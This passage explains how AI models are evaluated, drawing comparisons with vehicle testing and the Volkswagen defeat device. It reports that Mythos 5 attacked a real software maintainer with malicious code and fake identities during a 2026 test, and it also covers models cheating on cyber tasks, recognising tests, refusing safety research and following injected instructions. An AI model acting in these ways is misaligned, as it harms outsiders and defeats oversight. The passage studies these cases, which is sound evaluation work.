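The newest peer-reviewed comparison on Waymo's list, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues, 2025), covers 56.7 million driverless miles to January 2025. It compares the company's crash reports with police records for human drivers in the same places and on the same types of road. Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes that injured someone, set off an airbag or caused a suspected serious injury. The largest reduction was in injury crashes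 between vehicles at junctions, which were 96% less frequent (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). None of the 11 crash types was significantly more common for Waymo's cars than for human drivers.

Waymo's figures through June 2026 point the same way, with 82% fewer injury crashes and 95% fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or death. But Waymo says it has driven too few miles to draw a conclusion about deaths alone. At the national rate in the RAND calculation, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over the same 271 million miles. With so few expected, even a record of no deaths would fall just short of showing, with 95% confidence, that the cars are no worse than human drivers.

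The company under study supplied the mileage and did much of the analysis, so an outside check is valuable. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes such a check by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that insurers fund. The institute's researchers took federal crash reports from several companies for 2021 to 2024 and removed duplicates and incidents such as a car scraping its underside on a driveway. They judged that people would probably have reported only 22% of the remaining 736 crashes to the police. Waymo had 64 of these reportable crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers.

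The reduction varied between cities, from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than the human rate. IIHS could calculate rates only for Waymo, because federal rules require companies to report crashes but not mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types across companies, but such a comparison cannot show which company has the lowest crash rate.

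These studies provide much stronger evidence than track tests could, but that evidence came only after the public had begun riding in the cars. Waymo uses its own safety case, which draws on simulation and other tests, instead of these studies to decide whether new software is safe enough to release.

### The operating domain

An operating domain is the set of conditions in which an autonomous system is supposed to work, such as certain roads, speeds, weather or airspace. Stating the domain reduces what testers have to check. Waymo, for example, did not have to show that its cars could drive everywhere. A shuttle that stays below 30 km/h on a fenced campus needs no motorway tests, and a drone that inspects rural roofs needs no tests over a stadium.

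The human benchmark also has to match the domain. In Waymo's data, the benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, partly because dense streets are more dangerous. Comparing San Francisco's robotaxis with Phoenix's drivers would hide most of the robotaxis' advantage, and comparing Phoenix's robotaxis with San Francisco's drivers would exaggerate it. Waymo therefore adjusts the benchmark to reflect where in each city its cars drive most. Its published comparison leaves out freeways, where it has too few miles, and includes no city with much snow.

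Good results in one domain are only limited evidence that a vehicle is ready for another. Years of driving in Phoenix may show that a car handles cyclists well without showing how its sensors cope with a Boston snowstorm. Tests also need to cover the boundary of the domain. A car that isn't allowed to drive in heavy rain has to detect when the rain becomes heavy and stop somewhere safe, and a track with a rain machine is a good place to test this.

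### The car that recognised its test

All these methods depend on a machine behaving in the test as it would anywhere else. From 2008 to 2015, Volkswagen sold diesel cars that behaved differently. In the official emissions test, a car stands in a laboratory with its driven wheels on rollers while a driver follows a published pattern of speeds. The wheels turn, but the driver has no reason to steer.

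Volkswagen's software used the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure to detect whether the car was being tested. If the readings matched the official procedure, the car ran its pollution controls fully. Otherwise it weakened them, and some models then emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Such software is a defeat device under American law. Volkswagen's engineers wrote a fixed rule for detecting tests, whereas an AI model may recognise a test without being programmed to, a problem known as evaluation awareness.

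Engineers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy between laboratory and road emissions before regulators did. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, had hired them to measure diesel emissions on American roads. In 2013 they put portable instruments in three cars and drove them around California, taking one as far as Seattle. On the road, a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit for nitrogen oxides and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, although both had met the limit on laboratory rollers. The third car, a BMW, generally stayed within the limit on the road, which made it hard to blame the instruments or the route for the Volkswagens' results.

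The researchers published their results in 2014, and the California Air Resources Board and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began to investigate. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software update, but California tested cars in 2015 and found that emissions were still too high. The regulators then refused to certify the company's 2016 diesel models. Volkswagen admitted using the device in early September, and the EPA made the case public on 18 September 2015. The company later said that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

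The standard laboratory test was repeatable and precise, which made it easy for defeat devices to recognise. The European Union was already preparing a road test when the scandal broke. From September 2017 it required new car types to carry portable instruments on a drive of 90 to 120 minutes through town, countryside and motorway, in ordinary traffic. It kept the laboratory test because that is still the fairest way to compare two cars. In the United States, the EPA wrote to carmakers a week after exposing Volkswagen to say that it would add tests for defeat devices under other driving conditions, which it did not specify.

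## How government evaluators test frontier models

A test of a frontier model usually resembles one of NIST's robot courses more than a road trial. Evaluators have the model attempt a task many times and count the successes. But while a bomb squad can tell NIST which stairs its robot will have to climb, nobody can list everything a general-purpose model will have to do. Evaluators therefore start from a harm they want to prevent and look for a task that can safely stand in for it. *Declare and Justify* (2024), a paper on AI regulation, calls these "proxy tasks".

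In April 2026, for example, CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model. DeepSeek had published the model's weights, so CAISI could run it on cloud computers without the company's help.

### Turning a threat into a task

The dangers in CAISI's mandate include somebody using a model to break into computer systems. Because CAISI cannot let a model attack real systems, such as a bank's, it uses capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system and retrieves a hidden piece of data, the flag. CAISI (2026) made 285 difficult challenges from a platform developed by Arizona State University into a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. It also tested software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics, which are not dangers in themselves but help show how capable the model is overall.

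A single puzzle tests only part of what an intruder does, so UK AISI also uses cyber ranges, simulated networks where a model has to carry out an attack over a long series of steps. In spring 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of these attacks, according to AISI.

Biological and chemical risks are harder to test safely, because evaluators can't ask a model to make a pathogen and check the result. They can instead ask the model specialist questions or run "human uplift" studies, which measure how much it helps people with a harmful task. In October 2026, AISI published a test of whether coding agents could rebuild specialised biological AI tools from limited information. If they can, restricting access to the original tools offers less protection.

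Loss of control raises a different problem, because the danger is that a model will cause harm without being asked to. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* distinguishes capability tests, which measure what a model can do, from alignment tests, which must determine whether it will misbehave when it gets the chance.

### Drawing out the model's full ability

A low score may mean that the model is weak or that the tester used it badly. NIST deals with this problem in robot tests by letting the developer's expert drive the robot. CAISI used DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced one of the company's published scores to check that the model was running properly. For the cyber tasks, CAISI ran the model as an agent, with software that let it use tools, see the results and decide what to do next. The software came from Inspect, AISI's free testing framework.

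The number of tokens a model may use also affects its score. Tokens are the fragments of text that models read and write, and a larger allowance lets an agent make more attempts. CAISI allowed 1 million "weighted" tokens for the cyber tasks. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), AISI gave an Anthropic model up to 100 million tokens and found that performance was still improving at that limit. Giving every model the same cap makes a ranking fairer, but it may understate what a patient, well-funded attacker could achieve.

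AISI's ranges had no active defenders, so good results there did not show that the model could break into a well-protected network. An undefended target makes a model look more dangerous than it is, while a tight budget has the opposite effect.

When testing closed models, evaluators often use a version without the safeguards that the public version will have. They need a separate test to measure how well those safeguards work.

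### Scoring and comparison

A capture-the-flag challenge is scored on whether the model finds the flag, but the model may find it through a shortcut that the testers never intended. In July 2026 UK AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Staff therefore have to read the transcripts, which record what the model wrote and did. A long run can produce more text than anyone has time to read, so AISI has built software that picks out the passages that need attention. Another model often marks written answers, and evaluators have to check that model too.

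A score of 32% means little by itself, so evaluators compare it with something. One option is human effort. AISI sorts cyber tasks by length, as judged by how long a human expert would need, and found that the length models can manage alone was doubling every few months. CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 with other models. These are some of its results:

| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
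|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Breaking into systems | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| PortBench (not public) | Rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (not fully public) | Abstract reasoning | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science questions | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | 100% | 92% | 97% |

CAISI estimated DeepSeek's cyber score from a subset of the challenges. To combine all the results, it used a method from school examinations called item response theory. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

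p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI estimated each model's ability and each task's difficulty by finding the values that best fitted all the scores, giving its five fields equal weight. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time, and every 200 points of ability triple the odds of success. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800, a gap that multiplies the odds by about 12.5. GPT-5.5 should therefore solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 has an even chance of solving.

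The model matched American models about two months old in DeepSeek's own figures, but CAISI placed it about eight months behind the frontier, close to GPT-5. DeepSeek and CAISI used different benchmarks, and CAISI had committed to its own before seeing the results, which makes cherry-picking less likely.

The largest gaps in the table are on the two restricted benchmarks and the cyber challenges. A developer can train a model on public questions, deliberately or by accident, which may explain part of the difference but is unlikely to explain all of it, because the cyber challenges came from an existing platform. The science and mathematics tests were also so easy for all three models that their scores had little room to differ.

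AISI measured only cyber ability and found a smaller gap. Recent open models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, performed like closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. The eight-month estimate therefore depends on the choice of tasks, and a government that cares mainly about cyberattacks should give more weight to AISI's narrower measurement.

CAISI's first evaluation of DeepSeek models, in autumn 2025, also tested their security. An agent sorting a user's emails might come across one containing an instruction to send the user's passwords to a stranger. DeepSeek's most secure model was on average 12 times more likely than the American models to follow malicious instructions like this, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). A company choosing a model also needs the absolute rates, since a ratio of 12 could mean 12% against 1% or 60% against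 5%.

### Reporting the result

CAISI published its DeepSeek findings. Under its agreements with American companies, it can give a developer its findings while there is still time to change the model. According to NIST, experts from other agencies may take part in these evaluations and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce. The agreements also allow for testing in classified settings. A developer with such an agreement may therefore learn much more than the public.

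Evaluators in different countries have also begun to agree on how to test models. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that a network of AI testing bodies from nine countries and the European Union completed its first guidance on good practice in July 2026. Such guidance is much less detailed than NIST's building plans for a staircase.

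### AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra

UK AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release to see whether it would attack outsiders while working on a cybersecurity exercise. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model attacked outsiders more often than two earlier OpenAI models did. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people rely on, so it may harm anyone who installs it.

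*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, an AISI report (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026), gives results from this evaluation for eight models. In each of 100 automatically generated scenarios, the model had a cybersecurity challenge with a stated target and a summary of earlier failed attempts. It could keep working on the target or attack people who had nothing to do with the exercise, such as the maintainers of a public software project. Another model, Claude Opus 5, simulated the computers in these scenarios, making up a reply each time the model under test tried to do something.

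The evaluators recorded how far each run went, from investigating an outsider to trying to deliver malicious code. They also examined the models' chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before acting, to see why a model had stopped.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not going ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
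| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 300 | 32% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 500 | 7% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 500 | 1% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic) | 300 | 0.3% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 300 | 0% | Outside the task or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

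Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same score, but Opus 5.5's is more reassuring. GPT-5.5 held back mostly because an attack looked difficult, so it might behave worse where attacking is easier. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because 153 of its 200 runs reached the model's text limit before the test had finished.

A model can also avoid failing a test by refusing the task. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI company. It found no confirmed cases, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused to do the research. These refusals provide little evidence about how carefully the models would have done the work.

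### What zero failures can prove

NIST's formula for robots gives the same limit for AI models as for a car on a test track. After 1,000 independent trials without a harmful answer, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3% (at 95% confidence), or 3,000 harmful answers in a million requests. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, evaluators would need about 3 million trials without a harmful answer.

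On this basis, Opus 5.5's 300 clean runs would give an upper limit of about 1%, and GPT-5.5's 500 would give 0.6%. But each model went through the same 100 scenarios several times. If a model nearly always does the same thing when it repeats a scenario, the evaluators have only about 100 independent trials, and the limit rises to about 3% for both models. Writing 200 new scenarios would reduce the uncertainty more than rerunning the old ones.

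Even this limit holds only for situations like those in the test. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that testers can predict statistically how a model will do on tasks drawn from the same set, but that it is unclear how far an ability carries over to another setting. A model that succeeds at a dangerous task certainly has the ability, but a model that fails might succeed with a better prompt or tool.

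Waymo could sample real use by driving in the cities where it offers rides, but a general-purpose model has no comparable operating domain. Businesses add their own instructions and connect the model to tools that the evaluator has never seen. People also give each better model work they would not have trusted to the last one, so a record of past requests soon goes out of date.

Developers have the best records of real use. Most of those conversations are private, but developers can use their own staff's work instead. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, OpenAI's September 2026 system card (a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks) for GPT-6.1 Sol has a section on forecasting misbehaviour by simulating internal traffic from its coding agent. This is closer to real use than an invented scenario, though OpenAI's engineers are not typical users.

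Random sampling also represents attackers poorly, because they look for a request that works and keep trying. If a safeguard fails in 0.3% of independent attempts, someone who makes 1,000 attempts has about a 95% chance of getting through. In February 2026 AISI published an automated method for defeating the safeguards of even the best-defended systems, so attackers don't have to type every attempt by hand. An average failure rate may describe the risk from ordinary users fairly well but greatly understate the risk from a determined attacker.

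### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness can go well beyond noticing that a test is under way. In April 2026 UK AISI reported that it had put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sealed-off part of its research platform. The agent identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research, although staff had taken steps to prevent this.

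A model that recognizes it is being tested may look more or less dangerous than it is. If it thinks the people and computers in the test are imaginary, it may attack them more readily than it would attack real ones. If it thinks somebody is checking its conduct, it may behave unusually well.

Järviniemi and colleagues found signs of both. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 24%, and the other models in fewer than 10%. GPT-6 Astra's 32% attack rate may therefore have been different with a real internet connection, though its attacks still went beyond its instructions.

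The opposite problem arose with Anthropic's models. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of its runs, while its successors did so much more often. The drop from 60% for Mythos 5 to zero for Opus 5.5 could mean that Anthropic trained the newer model better, that the newer model noticed the test, or both. The researchers could not tell how much each contributed. Anthropic and AISI disagree about the explanation, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

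Evaluators can partly address the problem of models recognising tests by searching the chain of thought for suspicion and asking the model afterwards what it thought the test was for. In Mythos 5, they found far more awareness by asking than by searching, and the model identified the exercise as at least partly an alignment test in 45% of its answers. But the question itself may prompt the suspicion, and a model may recognise a test without writing that down. Evaluators can also set results aside, as AISI did when it left GPT-6 Astra out of its main analysis of one group of experiments because the model so often treated the setting as a simulation.

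Making the test more realistic is the most direct remedy, and AISI is working on it. Its researchers also advise evaluators to take bad behaviour seriously even when the model has written that the situation is not real, because models sometimes write this mistakenly. OpenAI's system card reports a rate of 0.76% for such statements in internal traffic, where the work was real. At that rate, a company that runs a million tasks could see thousands of cases.

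### The July 2026 incident

A proving ground has a fence, so a car that fails there should not hit a passer-by. AISI kept the models it tested on isolated virtual machines, but for its cyber tests it gave them internet access so that they would have the same tools as a human attacker. It had also switched off the developers' cyber filters.

On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. Staff soon found that Anthropic's Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real, public software project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI stopped the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert, but the behaviour had begun on 25 July.

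UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 122 runs with seven models. In ten of them, agents went beyond the task and acted against real people or organisations a total of 19 times. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. AISI found no resulting harm, though it wrote that harm had sometimes been only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it had depended on people being alert.

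AISI had opened the connection so that the agents could download tools, and none of them had broken out of the test environment. AISI had not told them to leave outsiders alone, because this had seemed unnecessary for models trained to behave well. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the challenge appear impossible to solve within the rules. But the mistake explains only part of the behaviour, since some agents with correct instructions did the same.

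AISI's researchers later replayed the most serious case without an internet connection. They gave Mythos 5 more and more information showing that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Even with 16 such clarifications, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. When they asked it separately whether continuing would harm somebody, its answer was usually yes. It attacked far less often when they explicitly told it not to, but still did so in three of 25 runs.

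Järviniemi and colleagues concluded that the model was probably engaging in "motivated reasoning". It gave poor reasons for believing that the maintainer was simulated, all of which favoured finishing the task. The researchers suspect that training rewarded this habit, but they lacked the information about Anthropic's training methods needed to check. Most of the other models they tried, with the exception of Opus 5.5, also attacked in situations where they said, if asked, that an attack would do harm.

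Anthropic published its own assessment, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), on the same day as AISI's. It found unsanctioned actions in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs. Arghire (2026) reported in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* that Anthropic judged the behaviour to be severe overreach and dishonesty. AISI and Anthropic had shared transcripts and discussed their findings, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two entirely separate investigations would be. AISI has also given METR, an independent research group, access for a review.

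### A tester's duty of care

The maintainer had never agreed to take part in a government test. A company that books a proving ground accepts some risk to its own car and staff, but AISI's test put strangers at risk, and they had no way of knowing about it. AISI had also switched off the developer's filters, which normally protect the public. A state tester that does this should replace that protection with its own and assume that the model will misbehave. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) likewise states that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected.

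AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that by 1 October it had tightened its controls on internet access, begun to monitor evaluations as they ran and changed how it designed them, and that it could resume most of its testing. The monitoring matters because the July alert had come from general network security, up to three days after the trouble began. Staff who monitor a test as it runs can intervene early, as a safety driver does in a vehicle trial.

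After an incident, a tester also has to check for earlier cases and tell the people affected. AISI notified GitHub, which hosted the software project, and worked with it to remove what the agents had left behind and to contact users. AISI had also scanned about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

Such searches can miss incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models got into real systems during tests built by an outside partner. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three of the cases. It found the fourth, from January, only while collecting transcripts for METR. A later search of about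 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

In November 2026 the Australian government published *Securing AI testing environments*, which warns organisations not to rely only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. It advises them to limit an agent's permissions, use passwords and keys that expire quickly, and rehearse an emergency shutdown. Proving grounds have long used similar controls, such as gates, speed limits and a person with a stop button.

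Stricter containment can make test results less reliable. AISI simulated everything in its GPT-6 Astra test to prevent harm, and the model usually wrote that its tool results were fake. AISI now wants controls that allow some connections and block others. For example, an agent might be able to download ordinary software but not message its developer. Evaluators would still have to check whether the blocked connections showed the model that it was being tested.

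## What developers let the tester see

A tester can buy a product like any other customer, use it under the maker's supervision, read the maker's documents and logs, test a version that the public never gets, or inspect the product's internals. These are listed roughly from the shallowest access to the deepest, but a regulator with extensive documents on a car's software may still know less about how the car brakes than someone who bought one. For anything beyond an ordinary purchase, the tester usually needs the maker's consent or a law that compels access.

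### Buying the product

NHTSA buys its test cars from dealers, so carmakers cannot send it specially strengthened ones. The agency owns the cars and can cut them open after testing.

Engineers who tested Volkswagen's diesels on the road proved without the company's help that the emissions were too high, but they could not prove why.

An evaluator that downloads a model's weights is in much the same position as NHTSA. When CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on cloud computers, DeepSeek could not watch the tests or change the model during them. A closed model stays on machines that the developer controls, so the developer can record every question, update the model or close the evaluator's account.

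A tester who buys the product as a customer also has to wait until it goes on sale. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos model had far-reaching hacking abilities and gave a preview to a small group of mainly American companies, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*. Nobody outside that group could buy access.

### Testing under the maker's supervision

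A maker that takes part in a test can offer an unreleased product and its own expertise. NIST lets a developer's expert drive the robot because it wants that expertise. Similarly, drone makers leased aircraft to an FAA test site so they could fly under the site's permission. The site knew the aircraft mainly from watching them fly and from what the makers chose to explain.

Even on a well-equipped track, watching a vehicle gives the tester limited information. The cameras at Singapore's test centre can show the transport authority that a car stopped for a dummy pedestrian, but not whether the software recognised the pedestrian from 40 metres away or from 10, which would matter a good deal on a wet road. The maker also knows when the test will take place and can prepare for it.

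European officials learned in 2026 how much this kind of access depends on goodwill. The European Commission spent weeks asking for access to Anthropic's Mythos model without success, while OpenAI shared a cybersecurity model with the Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models. In June, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that Anthropic was about to admit ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to the programme that let selected organisations try the model. According to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026), the Commission confirmed a month later that, following a US government export ban, the invitation had not yet led to effective access.

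The companies in that programme were using Mythos to find and repair weaknesses in software. ENISA could have learned a lot about the dangers to European systems from similar work, but it would have learned less about how well Anthropic's safeguards worked or how the model behaved without supervision.

### Documents and logs

A developer's documents can explain a system's design and record events that a tester would wait years to see. A company that wants EU type approval for a fully automated vehicle must describe the system, the conditions it is designed to operate in and its safety analysis, and must let auditors examine how the company manages safety. Inspectors can use this file to choose their tests. If the maker reports that low sun can blind a camera, for example, inspectors can drive the car towards low sun. But the file won't cover hazards that the maker missed.

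Carmakers have trade secrets too, and the UN regulation on automated lane keeping, which the EU applies, allows for them. The maker gives the authority a formal file. It keeps its confidential analyses but must open them to inspectors, who can read them at the company's engineering site.

In the United States, NHTSA has ordered companies since 2021 to report certain crashes involving automated driving. Companies can claim confidentiality for the software version, whether the car was inside its operating domain, and the written account of the crash. NHTSA still receives all three but withholds any claimed items from its public data. Tesla claimed confidentiality for the accounts of its early robotaxi crashes in 2025, whereas Waymo's were public. An outside researcher who wants to separate a scraped underside from a serious collision, as IIHS did, has much less information without the written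 account.

GAO found that the FAA, too, released little information about how research at the drone test sites related to the agency's plans. Officials were wary of saying more, partly because they wanted to protect customers' proprietary data. Yet representatives of all seven sites and at least 14 of the 18 site users GAO interviewed said that more information would help other researchers.

GAO chose those users to get a range of views, so they do not represent every customer. Some may also have wanted to read about their competitors' tests more than to publish their own. Even so, the companies whose secrets the FAA was protecting generally favoured more openness than the FAA did. A summary could disclose that a site had tested a way of detecting other aircraft, and its range, without explaining how to build the sensor. GAO recommended that the FAA share more while protecting proprietary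 data, and the FAA agreed.

AI developers' records raise the same problem. A transcript can show that a model attacked an outsider and what it wrote beforehand, but not what in its training led to the attack. AISI's researchers ran into this limit when they investigated Mythos 5's behaviour in the July 2026 incident.

Ordinary customers may not see even complete transcripts. In 2024 OpenAI decided to show users a summary of its reasoning models' chains of thought instead of the full text, citing competitive advantage as one reason.

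### Special versions and the CAISI agreements

Safeguards can hide most of a model's knowledge. Suppose a model could correctly answer 60% of a set of questions about dangerous biology, but its public version refuses 98 out of every 100. A customer who asked 100 questions would get about one correct answer, while an evaluator using a version without safeguards would get about 60. The customer's result describes the product on sale, but a person who defeated the safeguards or stole the weights could get the evaluator's result.

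The US government obtained this kind of access by agreement. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, signed memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release and provided for joint research on measuring and reducing risks. By the end of that year the institute and its British counterpart had published joint findings on one model from each company.

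The Trump administration kept these partnerships but renegotiated the terms. NIST attributed the changes to instructions from the commerce secretary and to the president's AI Action Plan. When CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, a spokesperson told Axios that the arrangements with OpenAI and Anthropic were "ongoing".

The agreements cover testing of models with reduced or removed safeguards, and also testing in classified settings. Classified testing could let evaluators ask questions that contain secrets, for example about the design of a weapon, without leaving those questions in a company's ordinary records.

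In September 2025, Anthropic said it had given American and British evaluators several versions of one system, ranging from a model with no safeguards to one with all of them. It also gave them documents about the safeguards, along with the scores that the system's filters assigned to messages. By Anthropic's account, the evaluators found a general method for getting past the safeguards, and the company redesigned that part of the system instead of just blocking the method. A customer who saw only refusals would have had a harder time working out which filter to attack.

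An evaluator who tests a special version of a model must still trust the developer about how it compares with the released one. The developer may keep training the model after the test or release it with different tools. NHTSA avoids this problem by testing the car that customers buy. CAISI's agreements also cover models already in use, so it can partly avoid the problem by repeating some tests on the public version and looking for differences.

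NIST's announcement summarises the agreements without reproducing them. It leaves out several terms that would help an outsider judge them:

- how long before release CAISI receives a model, and whether the developer has to wait for the results
- whether a developer must supply a version without safeguards if CAISI asks for one
- who pays for the computing
- whether CAISI may publish its findings without the developer's consent
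- what the renegotiation changed for OpenAI and Anthropic

The government has kept other terms private. In August 2026 officials told a handful of technology companies that they would not publish a new framework for voluntary government reviews of advanced models, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026). People in the industry worried that other companies would not volunteer for a review they knew so little about.

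Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed test plan could help a developer prepare its model for the test. Disclosing a notice period or a rule on publication would not help a developer do this.

### The request to put American testers first

In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. According to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), Politico first reported the request, citing a senior administration official and another person familiar with the matter. A British official confirmed it to Bloomberg the next day.

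*White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) traces the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. The administration wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models. A senior official also gave another reason: "Because they're American companies".

Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from AISI. It said at the time that only a set of American organisations could use the model and that it was working with the US government to widen access. Earlier in the year, the US government had also blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, according to Stan, who cites Bloomberg.

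On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had already reversed the request, so developers could again give AISI early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). AISI did test Mythos 5.1, one of the eight models in its study of attacks on outsiders.

A delay of this sort still allows a test but can make the result less useful. If American evaluators need three weeks and the developer plans to release the model in four, British evaluators have one week to find a problem and the developer has almost no time to fix it. If both worked at the same time, they could also check each other's results before the release.

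AISI had the staff and money to test Mythos 5.1 when it came out and, as far as is publicly known, had done nothing to lose Anthropic's cooperation. Its access still depended on a third party, because the developers are American and no British law required them to provide the model. Britain's vehicle testers face less of this risk because they can buy a foreign car once it is on sale there.

### The European power to demand access

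The European Union's AI Act does oblige developers to provide access. The European Commission's *Article 92*, the official text of the relevant provision, allows the AI Office to evaluate a general-purpose model on either of two grounds. The Office may check whether the developer is obeying the Act if the information it has already demanded is insufficient. It may also investigate systemic risks, which are risks from the most capable models that could cause harm across the Union. In both cases it must first consult a board of representatives from the member states.

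The Commission can request access through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another, or through other technical means, including source code. It must state its reasons, set a deadline and name the possible fines, and the developer must then comply. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that blocking an evaluation "is finable on its own", whatever the evaluation might have found.

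This power took effect on 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, lists what the Commission may ask for, including the model's weights, the computers that host it, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it is running. Access may extend to everything the developer's own employees can see.

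The regulation also covers some practical ways a developer could frustrate a test. For example, the Commission may set a minimum speed. The 3 million trials needed to rule out a failure rate above one in a million would take about five weeks at one answer per second, and less than four days at ten per second. The Commission may also order the developer to switch off any logging that would record the Commission's access, so that the developer cannot study the questions and train the model to pass.

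Before the power began, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that once it did, the Commission would ensure it received access to Mythos if needed, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*.

So far the Commission appears to have used the Act to request information but not access to a model. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August, and Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices* reports that they went to more than 30 companies.

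In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that the AI Office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays reporting by Euronews, links the requests to incidents in which the companies' agents broke into outside organisations. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient.

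*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission later asked both companies for more information, including how many incidents had occurred and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor. By then, several campaign groups and researchers had written to EU leaders urging that evaluations come next. They argued that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves, and that the EU needs the capacity to check those declarations.

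The slow start partly follows from the law. To evaluate a model for compliance, the AI Office has to show that its formal requests for information fell short, so it sees documents before it sees the model. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* also describes technical talks with developers as the AI Office's "first tool of choice". The AI Office doesn't have to show that its requests fell short when it evaluates a model for systemic risks, so it could start those evaluations sooner.

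Two legal problems might still limit the power. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers models that escape while a developer is still testing them, a question raised in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). An American export order could also forbid what a European decision requires. Anthropic would then have to break one government's rules or persuade one of the two to make an exception.

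### The dispute over query-only access

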